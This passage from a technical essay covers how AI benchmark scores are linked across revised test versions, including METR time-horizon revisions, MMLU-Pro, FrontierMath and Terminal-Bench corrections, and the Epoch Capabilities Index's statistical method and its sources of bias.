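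The case shows that keeping the same questions isn't enough. An item can become harder because of what comes before it or how the test presents it, and each change can look harmless when checked alone. In AI evaluation, an item's context includes the prompt, the answer format, the harness and the compute limits.

NAEP's staff investigated because a sudden collapse in reading was hard to believe. Evaluators expect AI scores to rise, so if a change in the test raised scores by the same amount, they could easily mistake it for progress.

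The 1990 study advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." AI evaluators can't follow this advice for long, because benchmarks saturate. The study's more practical recommendation was to use new items for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. The equivalent for AI would be to run the old and new benchmarks side by side for at least two generations of models before dropping the old one.

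### AI models as test takers

Unlike pupils, AI models can take every test, in any order, without getting tired or remembering the first test when they take the second. The single-group design, in which the same test-takers take both tests, is often impractical with people but is the natural choice for models. Evaluators can also give a new test to an old model years later if the developer still offers the model unchanged, whereas schools cannot retest past pupils as they were.

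The weakness is that the models are few and similar to each other. Many share a developer, training data or methods, so they tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same test. Suppose that models' relative performance on the two tests varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Twelve unrelated models would give an estimate of the difference in difficulty between the tests with a standard error of 0.14 logits. If the deviations of any two models correlate at 0.5, the standard error is 0.37, no better than with two unrelated models. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the standard error cannot fall below 0.35.

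Evaluators should therefore link the two tests using models that have taken both, drawn from as many developers as possible and spread across the range of ability where both tests still measure well. They should leave out any model that the designers used to filter the new test's questions, and any model whose developer may have trained it on the old test's questions.

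## The same models on the old and the new test: what direct comparisons show

Evaluators can run the same models on an old benchmark and its successor, but few have measured how the two sets of scores relate. The main attempt is an independent preprint that Costa released in August 2026. It audits the public results of 62 AI models and includes two small links between tests. One connects two versions of a test that measures how long a task models can complete, and the other connects MMLU to MMLU-Pro. Some benchmark makers have also run the same models on two versions of a test, but they usually report only how the scores and rankings changed.

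### METR's two sets of tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 it revised its task set and moved to a new harness. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that the set grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which left 102 unchanged. It published horizons on both versions for seven models:

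| Model | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Costa fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons of seven models tested on both versions. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If the slope were 1, the new version would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. With a slope of 1.206, a tenfold gain on the old version corresponds to about a sixteenfold gain (10^1.206) on the new one, with a 95% interval from 10.5-fold to 25-fold.

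The revision alone can therefore shorten the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double. If horizons grow exponentially, the new doubling time is the old one divided by the slope. The table compares this prediction with METR's figures.

| Models released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Version 1.0 divided by 1.206 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 137 days |
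| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 90 days |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old values for models before 2023 | 162 days |

The trends and the slope come largely from the same models, so the match in the first two rows is not independent confirmation. The match does show how much a modest stretch affects the growth rate. Since 2024, horizons have grown about tenfold a year on the old version and about seventeenfold on the new.

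METR did not rerun any model from before 2023, so it joined old values for those models to new values for later ones. The identical figures in the last row therefore do not show that the versions agree over the longer period. If the same stretch applied to the earlier models, the doubling time would be 162 days, but no model from those years has results on both versions to test this.

Readers can easily mistake a change in the test for new information about AI. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the faster estimates as the most important part of the update and contrasts the earlier seven-month doubling time with the trend since 2024. Most of that contrast comes from the choice of starting year, because the old version of the test already gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024. The revision shortened this to 89 days.

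### What the METR slope rests on

The stretch depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4. Their horizons fell by about half on average, while those of the five newer models, all from 2025, rose by about a quarter. A line fitted to the five newer models alone has a slope of 1.03 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.47). The interval is too wide to show whether the new version stretches differences among recent models.

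Costa left out one model at a time to check whether any single model drove the result, and the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275. This check can't reveal the dependence on GPT-4, because removing one version of GPT-4 leaves the other in the data.

The change of harness also complicates the comparison. METR ran three models on all four combinations of old or new tasks and old or new harness, which separates the effects of the two changes. The table gives the models' time horizons in minutes.

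| Model | Old tasks, old harness | Old tasks, new harness | New tasks, old harness | New tasks, new harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks account for o3's longer horizon. For GPT-4o, the new harness alone cut the horizon by about a third on the old tasks but made little difference on the new ones. METR concludes that the harness explains a relatively small share of the changes overall. This is plausible for recent models, but less certain for the older ones that the slope depends on.

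A model's measured horizon can change when METR changes its analysis, even if the tasks and harness stay the same. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had made its fitted curves too shallow, overstating the horizons of strong models and understating those of weak ones. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

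This may explain a small discrepancy in the slope, which is 1.26 for the seven pairs that METR published in January but 1.206 in Costa's analysis. Costa collected his data in August, after a correction that would have pulled the strong and weak models closer together on the new version. Anyone linking the two versions should therefore recalculate both sets of horizons with the same method.

### Why the scale decides whether MMLU-Pro is a shifted copy

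Costa's other link uses six models that have scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. He fitted a line to the scores on four scales and got a different slope on each. On logits, the slope was 0.976, with a 95% interval from 0.793 to 1.159, so MMLU-Pro appeared to lower every model's score by the same amount. On raw percentages, the differences between models appeared almost a third larger on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

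Suppose a new test is exactly one logit harder than the old one. A model that scores 60% on the old test would score 36% on the new one, and a model that scores 90% would score 77%. The gap between them is 1.79 logits on both tests, but it grows from 30 to 41 percentage points because the stronger model was close to the ceiling of the old test.

The next table compares the slopes in this example with Costa's. The probit scale is much like the logit scale but is based on the normal distribution.

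| Scale | Costa's slope | Slope in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Probit | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Percentage | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.98 | 1.90 |

A simple shift in logits therefore reproduces the whole pattern. The slopes of 1.31 and 1.98 are not evidence that MMLU-Pro separates models better than this shift alone would.

Logarithms suit time horizons, which have no upper limit, but a scale for percentages must account for the limits at both 0% and 100%. Costa cautions that these limits alone don't make either the logit or the probit correct. The logit and probit slopes fall on opposite sides of 1, so the data can't show whether a unit of ability is slightly smaller or slightly larger on the new test.

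Guessing affects the difference in difficulty more than the slope. If the tests in the example had the same chance scores as MMLU and MMLU-Pro, about 25% and 10%, rescaling the scores so that guessing earns zero would leave the slope at about 0.99 but reduce the difference in difficulty from 1.0 to about 0.8 logits. An analyst who ignored guessing would mistake the loss of lucky answers for greater difficulty.

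A slope near 1 also does not prove that the tests measure the same skill, since MMLU-Pro requires more reasoning. If six models are about equally good at recalling facts and at reasoning, their scores on the two tests would fall close to a straight line, even if a model much better at one than the other would not fit it. Costa therefore presents the comparison as a test of the assumptions behind linking, not as a conversion table.

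### How many common models a link needs

Costa also calculated how far a slope would have to be from 1 for these links to detect the difference. He used the usual standard of 80% power, meaning that a study would detect a difference of that size four times out of five.

| Link | Common models | Smallest departure detected with 80% power | Models needed to detect 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR 1.0 to 1.1, logarithms | 7 | 25% | 31 |
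| MMLU to MMLU-Pro, logits | 6 | 25% | 23 |

The MMLU result is weak evidence for a pure shift, because a 10% increase or decrease in the score differences between models would usually go undetected.

The last column assumes that the noise and the spread of the models stay the same. Spread matters because the standard error of a slope is

SE = s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where s is the typical distance of the models from the line, xᵢ is a model's score on the old test, on whichever scale the analyst uses, and x̄ is the average. Doubling the spread of the old scores halves the error, which would otherwise take about four times as many models. If evaluators chose half the models near each end of the range in METR's table, fewer than 20 would probably be enough to detect a 10% departure. They would still want a few in the middle to check that the relationship is straight.

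METR's data could already support a better link, because METR used version 1.1 to re-estimate 14 models that all had earlier estimates. If the noise and spread stayed the same, using all 14 would reduce the smallest detectable departure from 25% to about 15%.

Costa fitted his lines with ordinary least squares, which treats the old scores as exact. Error in those scores flattens the line. If the errors in the two versions are unrelated, the fitted slope is on average the true slope multiplied by

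1 − (variance of the error in old scores / total variance of old scores)

METR's 95% intervals often extend about a factor of two in each direction, which implies a standard error of half a doubling. The seven models' old horizons have a standard deviation of about 2.1 doublings. Errors of this size would make the fitted slope about 6% too low, though the actual bias is probably smaller because the two versions share many tasks and therefore many errors. For the five models from 2025, whose horizons are much closer together, the same error could reduce the slope by almost a third. Using only models with similar horizons therefore makes a link biased as well as imprecise. Costa acknowledges the problem and recommends methods that allow for error in both scores.

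Least squares also treats each model as independent evidence, but all seven models in METR's table come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and two are versions of the same model. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the published interval. For the same reason, the 23 to 31 models in Costa's estimate would need to be reasonably unrelated.

### FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench: stable rankings are not enough

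Two benchmark makers each ran models on a faulty version of their benchmark and then on a corrected one. Most of the items stayed the same, so these versions should be among the easiest to link.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier and removed seven. That leaves 31 unchanged problems that could serve as anchors. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces Epoch's statement that it had added scores on the new version for selected notable models. For the whole benchmark, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports similar rankings and higher scores across the board.

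Similar rankings do not make old and new scores comparable. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, lists old and new scores for two systems, taken from secondary sources. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4. Google's AI co-mathematician went from 48% to about 76%, although its earlier run was exempt from the computing limits that applied to other models.

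These pairs allow a rough check of a simple correction. For its pooled scale, Epoch AI assumes that 40% of the old Tier 4 problems were faulty and rescales the old scores so that 60% counts as full marks. This raises GPT-5.5's old score to 59%, which is 13 points below its score on the corrected test, and the co-mathematician's to 80%, which is 4 points above. With so few problems, both differences could be due to chance. The rescaled scores are much closer to the new ones than the raw scores are, but two systems run under different conditions can't establish how accurate the correction is.

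When a model has scores on both versions, Epoch includes only the score from the new version in its pooled scale. This avoids counting many of the same problems twice, but it discards the most direct evidence of how the versions relate.

More agents have scores on both the old and new versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of version 2.0, found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. In one example from Terminal-Bench (2026), the instructions asked for one database language and the tests expected another. The audit compared 19 agents on version 2.0 and the corrected version 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, and the rankings on the two versions had a Spearman correlation of 0.958.

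A Spearman correlation measures only how well the order is preserved. A correlation of 0.958 across 19 agents means that a typical agent moved by one or two places. The correlation would be 1 even if the new version doubled every gap between agents, so it can't show whether gains are the same size on both versions. METR's seven models, for example, rank in the same order on both versions, but the slope is well above 1. Benchmark makers who publish results for the same models on both versions should report the slope and the shift as well as the ranking.

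The Terminal-Bench audit also shows why the harness has to stay fixed. Running the same OpenAI model with Terminus 2 instead of OpenAI's Codex lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, far more than the largest change between versions. Raising the limits on each task closed the gap, which suggests that the lower scores came mainly from the model running out of time.

Mixing results from different evaluators carries a similar risk. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's own 16 runs averaged 55%. An analyst who took the old-test score from the developer and the new-test score from an independent evaluator could introduce an error of about 0.4 logits for that model.

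Terminal-Bench now marks such breaks with version numbers, increasing the first number whenever changes to the tasks or the agents' environment mean that models have to be rerun. The jump to version 4.0 followed changes to computing resources and the removal of tasks that the latest models always solved. Analysts can see from the numbering when old results no longer apply, but someone still has to rerun older models to link the versions. Removing the easiest tasks also makes older models less useful for the link, because it removes some of the tasks they are most likely to solve.

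### Models that evaluators can no longer run

Delay can make these reruns impossible. METR's version 1.1 covers only 14 of the 33 models METR had measured on version 1.0. According to METR, some of the other 19 were no longer publicly available; some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the harness; and some were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR does not say how many models fell into each group, so the share lost to withdrawal is unknown.

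METR avoided this problem for two models, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, by running them on the new tasks before their developer withdrew them. The new harness was not ready, so METR had to use the old one. This was a good compromise, because a result with a known difference in harness is more useful than no result. The early GPT-4 appears to be one of the two older models on which the METR slope depends.

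Epoch reports only models that it can run itself, so it has no results of its own for models that were never available to outsiders, such as Google's PaLM and Gopher.

Benchmark makers can also reduce the overlap between old and new tests by choosing to drop models. On 8 July 2026, Google moved Android Bench, its test of Android programming, to a new framework. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) shows that Google archived six models the same day, including Claude Opus 4.6 and two of OpenAI's open-weight models. Archiving may only remove a model from the current leaderboard, and anyone can still run the open-weight ones. But rerunning the outgoing models would be most valuable when the framework changes.

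Open-weight models are the natural safeguard against withdrawal, because a developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. Costa recommends that evaluators rerun a fixed panel of these models on each new test. None of the 35 open-weight models in his audit has a METR horizon, so the METR record depends entirely on models that developers can withdraw. When the best models are closed, a panel of only open-weight models would miss the top of the range, so evaluators would need to add closed models while they are still available.

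The maker of a new benchmark should choose the models to run on both tests before the old one saturates completely. About 20 to 30 well-spread and reasonably unrelated models would be enough to detect a distortion of about 10%. Evaluators should run them all with the same harness and limits, repeat the runs to measure the noise, and keep the result for every item. If the harness also has to change, they should run a smaller group on both tests with both harnesses, as METR did with three models. They should run the older models first, since those are usually the first to become unavailable.

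## Pooled scores: estimating one scale from many overlapping benchmarks

Few benchmark makers plan which models will be tested on both the old benchmark and the new one, but developers and evaluators have published scores for most prominent models on several benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used these unplanned overlaps to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Analysts can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks they were tested on. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's public scale for AI models, is built on the same method.

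### One curve for each benchmark

The method assumes that a model's score depends on only three numbers:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the slope of its S-curve. Ho and colleagues used total scores because many benchmarks have no published results for individual items, so MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, provides one number per model.

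The scores came from Epoch AI's collection. Epoch had run five of the benchmarks itself and took the rest from leaderboards and developers' reports. The team left out models with three or fewer scores and, in the main analysis, results from before 2023. That left 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 that would exist if every model had been run on every benchmark. The team used these scores to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. They set two of these values by convention and estimated the other 253, which gave them about five scores per estimate.

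The fitting starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares program then adjusts all of them together to minimise

Σ (actual score − predicted score)² + a penalty on large values

The penalty (regularisation) keeps estimates from becoming extreme where there are few data. The calculation takes a few seconds. It does not use release dates, computing budgets or task lengths, so any rise in capabilities over time is a result rather than an assumption.

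Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had already proposed in 2024 that a few principal components, which are weighted combinations of benchmark scores, explain much of the variation between language models. According to Ho and colleagues, these components rise in step with the logarithm of training compute within certain families of models. Ordinary principal component analysis needs a score for every model on every benchmark, so it can't be used on a table that is four-fifths empty. Ho and colleagues' method can use such a table, but it assumes that one number per model is enough.

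### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

The scores determine only α(C − D), and many combinations of slope α, capability C and difficulty D give the same product, a problem statisticians call a lack of identifiability. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 1.0, and a model has a capability of 1.60. The product is 4 × (1.60 − 1.0) = 2.4. Adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves it at 4 × (2.60 − 2.0) = 2.4. Multiplying every original capability and difficulty by 10 and dividing every slope by 10 also leaves it unchanged, at 0.4 × (16 − 10) = 2.4.

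On the scale that Ho and colleagues fixed with WinoGrande, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. Neither figure means anything alone, but the relative sizes of the gaps between scores stay the same however the scale is fixed. For example, o1-mini at its high setting scored 2.16, about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Choosing another benchmark as the reference changed the estimates slightly. With pure least squares, this choice would only relabel the scale, so the changes probably come from the penalty, which depends on how large the numbers are.

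### How common models carry the link

Take two invented benchmarks that both have a slope of 4. The easy one has a difficulty of 1.0 and the hard one 2.4. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 92% | 4% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 99.9% | 73% |

An analyst who knows the slopes and the easy benchmark's difficulty can use GPT-4's scores to estimate the hard benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4's 92% on the easy benchmark has a logit of 2.44. Dividing by the slope puts GPT-4 0.61 above that benchmark, at 1.61. Its 4% on the hard benchmark has a logit of −3.18, which puts that benchmark 0.79 above GPT-4, at 2.40. GPT-5's 73% on the hard benchmark then puts GPT-5 0.25 above it, at 2.65. Because GPT-4 has scores on both benchmarks, the analyst can place GPT-5 on the same scale without its score on the easy one.

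GPT-5 would be a very poor link. A score of 99.9% on the easy benchmark puts its capability at 2.73, and 99.5% puts it at 2.32, but on a 500-question test those scores differ by only two questions. GPT-4 is a better link, but its score is still near the floor of the hard benchmark. If it had scored 6% there instead of 4%, the estimates for the hard benchmark and for GPT-5 would both be 0.11 lower.

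A third benchmark between the two strengthens the link. The next table adds one with a difficulty of 1.7 and the same slope, along with more of the paper's capability estimates.

| Model | Capability | Easy (1.0) | Middle (1.7) | Hard (2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 83% | 23% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 92% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 96% | 57% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 98% | 75% | 15% |
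| o1-mini (high) | 2.16 | 99% | 86% | 28% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 99.9% | 98% | 73% |

Claude 2.0 is within the informative range of the easy and middle benchmarks, and o1-mini is within the informative range of the middle and hard ones. If every score has a chance error of about two points, the estimated difference in difficulty between the easy and hard benchmarks has an error of about 0.15 when they are linked through GPT-4 alone. Linking them through the middle benchmark, using Claude 2.0 and o1-mini, reduces the error to about 0.07, even though it adds a step.

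In practice the slopes are unknown too, so two benchmarks need at least two models in common, and a third to check the fit. The program uses every overlap at once, so nobody has to pick the links by hand. Scores on the flat parts of a curve have little effect on the estimate of a model's capability. For example, raising GPT-5's capability by 0.1 raises its expected score by 7 points on the hard benchmark but by only 0.05 points on the easy one, where the curve is flat.

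A pooled scale should keep saturated tests because they help place older models on the scale, even though they provide almost no information about the newest ones. Epoch AI's index includes MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and other old benchmarks, as one of its makers confirmed in a reply to a reader in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

### A rate of progress, and a check against time horizons

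Among models that set a new record when they came out, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's rise is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5. This average can hide changes of speed within the period.

The rate does not depend heavily on any particular benchmark. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the scale 100 times, the median rate was 0.54 and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The rate is more sensitive to the period covered, and adding about 100 scores from before 2023 lowered it to 0.42.

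Those early scores also rest on weak links. The estimated gap is about 0.6 units between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about 1.0 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although many people found the second step less impressive. One explanation the paper offers is that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual. Another is that the GPT-3 estimate is unreliable because few models and benchmarks from that time overlap.

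As an outside check, the team compared capabilities with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The line accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Scores on GPQA Diamond alone gave an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. The formula gives a horizon of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, about 30% below the 5.4 minutes from METR's first task set, and 181 minutes for GPT-5, about 30% above METR's 138. With this formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year means the horizon doubles about every four months.

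The match supports using the scale to compare generations of models. It is weaker evidence about models released close together, since any two measures that rise steeply over the same years will correlate strongly. Repeating the comparison on the current index would not be an independent test, because Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the index.

The fit to individual scores is looser, with predictions typically missing the actual score by about 10 percentage points. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a miss that size at a score of 50% corresponds to about 0.1 units of capability, or more than two months of progress at the frontier. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the error, but the ten best models in the paper were all within about 0.2 units of each other, so their exact order is uncertain.

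The data also can't establish the shape of the curve, because a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted scores as well as the S-curve did. The two shapes differ most near those ends, and linking old benchmarks to new ones relies on scores there.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index today

Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its five authors work there. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index is an independent product and Epoch holds all the rights to it. The index included nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, 41 in June 2026, and 59 in September, when it covered 264 models.

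Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains how Epoch prepares the scores. Epoch first rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing earns zero. With four options, a score of 40% becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%. When it knows a benchmark's error rate, Epoch also corrects the scores for faulty items, as it does for the original FrontierMath.

If a model has results at several reasoning settings or from several providers, Epoch takes the highest score on each benchmark. This suits an index of what models can do at their best. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck, so a model tested at many settings gains a small advantage. Its index value may also combine scores from settings that no user would run together.

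The original fit gave one best estimate for each number. The current version is Bayesian, which means that it produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as the reasons for the change. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the S-curve stays the same, but the scatter of scores around it now depends on the expected score μ:

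standard deviation = 2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

Epoch estimates σ_b, the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%, separately for each benchmark. If σ_b is 10 points, the standard deviation is 4.4 points at an expected score of 95% and 2 points at 99%. Least squares penalized a five-point miss equally everywhere on the curve.

The change gives nearly saturated tests more influence. With noise of 10 points, a score around 95% now carries about a quarter as much information about capability as a score around 50%, up from less than a twentieth in the least-squares fit. Getting the ceiling right therefore matters more than before.

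The Bayesian version barely constrains capabilities and difficulties, but it pulls each benchmark's slope toward the typical slope of the others, so most benchmarks with few scores get fairly ordinary slopes. Slopes can still differ a lot. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty, but going from 20% to 80% takes a model about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

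A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after rescaling, to enter the fit. Until at least September, any four scores were enough. The stricter rule excludes models tested only on benchmarks far too easy or too hard for them, because estimates of their capability would be mostly guesswork. If a model qualifies, the fit also includes its scores outside that range.

Two models fix the public scale. Epoch stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150:

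ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

With the paper's values of 1.81 and 2.65, one unit of capability equals about 24 ECI points, so the paper's rate of progress is about 13 points a year. Epoch AI later estimated 14 points a year for record-setting models since September 2024. The two estimates are close, but they share much of their data.

The table shows some of Epoch's values from September 2026.

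| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
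| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The intervals describe each model's position relative to the two fixed models, so they are narrow near 150 and wider further away. The three models at the bottom of the table are less than a point apart, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Their order may still be reliable, because an error in the stretch of the scale would move all three together. Judging the order requires the uncertainty of the difference between two models' scores, which the Bayesian version can supply.

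In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Taken at face value, this score puts the model further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Why past values change

Epoch fits all the scores together, so new data can change a model's fitted value even if nobody has retested the model. The table compares values from different dates.

| Model | Earlier value | September 2026 |
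|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 in April, 160 in June | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 in June | 162.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 138.8, at the high setting | 141.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 142.0, at the medium setting | 145.9 |

The April figure comes from Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, and the June figures come from the news site ProPakistani. The earlier values for the two smaller models come from an older Epoch AI table. That table lists a separate score for each reasoning setting, while the September values use each model's best score at any setting. Part of the smaller models' rise, especially GPT-5 mini's, may therefore come from this change in reporting. GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 each rose by one to two points between June and September, and the gap between them hardly changed.

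A model's estimated capability can change when new scores for that model are added. New scores for other models can also change a benchmark's estimated difficulty or slope, and with it the estimated capability of every model tested on that benchmark.

A model's ECI can also change when the capability estimate for one of the two fixed models changes. Suppose a new model has a capability of 3.15 on the paper's scale. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, the new model's ECI is 161.9. If new data lower GPT-5's capability by 0.02, GPT-5 still gets 150 by definition, but the new model's ECI rises to 162.7 even though its own capability estimate is still 3.15. The same revision changes GPT-4's ECI by only about a tenth of a point, because GPT-4's capability is close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

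The version of GPT-5 set at 150 has also changed, from GPT-5 at its medium setting when the index began, according to Epoch AI, to GPT-5 with its best score on each benchmark. Assigning 150 to a stronger version makes each point represent slightly more capability.

Epoch AI describes these shifts as slight and says it may revisit the two reference values. The shifts are small compared with a year of progress, but as large as the gaps between leading models. Subtracting June's score of 161 for Fable 5 from November's 174 for Fable 5.2 would mix real progress with up to five months of revisions. Analysts should take both scores from the same edition and record its date.

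### New benchmarks that look too hard

The scale is least reliable at the top, where the hardest benchmarks have few high scores. A benchmark's slope and difficulty are hard to tell apart when every model scores near zero. Suppose a model with a capability of 2.0 scores 2% on a new test and one with 2.2 scores 4%. The curve through both points has a slope of 3.6 and a difficulty of 3.09. If the first model had scored 1%, the slope would be 7.1 and the difficulty 2.65. A change of one percentage point in one score therefore moves the estimated difficulty by 0.44, which is almost ten months of progress at the frontier.

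Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimated the newest benchmarks' difficulty for this reason, and they gave those estimates wider error bars. The error mostly disappears once models reach the steep part of the curve. Until then it can exaggerate a breakthrough, because the first model to score 50% on a benchmark gets a capability estimate equal to the benchmark's overestimated difficulty. Later data would lower that estimate. The typical slope in the Bayesian version should reduce the problem, but it can't replace the missing scores.

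### Benchmarks that count more than once

The least-squares fit weights each benchmark's score equally, however many items the benchmark has. A benchmark split into two halves of similar difficulty therefore counts twice, although the models have answered no new questions. For example, if three benchmarks put a model's capability at 2.0 and a fourth puts it at 2.5, the simple average is 2.13. Splitting the fourth raises the average to 2.20, a gain of almost two ECI points.

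The authors acknowledge this and suggest using results on individual questions once enough benchmarks publish them. The public index still uses each benchmark's total score. It includes several pairs of related tests, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, or the computer-use tests OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. Epoch avoids this overlap for the two versions of FrontierMath, but for the other pairs, a developer whose models do well on that type of task gets credit twice.

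The choice of benchmarks determines what the scale measures, and the paper's collection probably leaned toward mathematics and reasoning. The authors reply that anyone can refit the scale with different benchmarks or weights if enough models have taken the chosen tests. This is an advantage over an index with fixed components, but few readers will refit the scale, and most will quote the published number.

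### Scores from different harnesses and from developers

Most outside leaderboards do not run every model with the same harness. The formula has no term for the harness, so a better harness raises the model's estimated capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a harness that raises a score from 50% to 60% adds 0.10 units to the capability implied by that benchmark. If only one model benefits, its scores on other benchmarks dilute the error. If harnesses improve for all new models on most benchmarks, the error doesn't average out, and some of the measured progress comes from the software around the models.

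Ho and colleagues limited the problem by leaving out systems built for one benchmark, such as the many agents designed for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch also runs some tests itself with consistent settings, but in September these made up 13 of the index's 59 benchmarks, so most of the evidence still comes from outside Epoch.

Developers' own reports supply another 14 of the benchmarks, mostly older ones such as MMLU and HellaSwag. A developer can leave out the tests on which its model did badly. Suppose a model is tested on eight equally informative benchmarks, the resulting capability estimates scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the developer reports only the best four. The average of those four would be about 0.07 units too high, or nearly two ECI points. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that this could bias the index, but says that Epoch's own runs and independent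 leaderboards reduce the bias because their results are published whether good or bad. They help least with older models, many of whose estimates depend on the benchmarks that developers reported.

Developers can also train for the benchmarks they expect to report. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating capabilities separately from two groups of benchmarks released in 2024 or later, those that at least one major developer had reported and those that none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to more than two months of frontier progress. But random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the reference benchmark.

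With only nine or ten benchmarks in each group, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also compares averages over all models, so it would not reveal whether one developer trains for benchmarks much more than the rest. Epoch AI now says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail the best closed ones.

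## Item-level calibration: keeping one scale while the questions change

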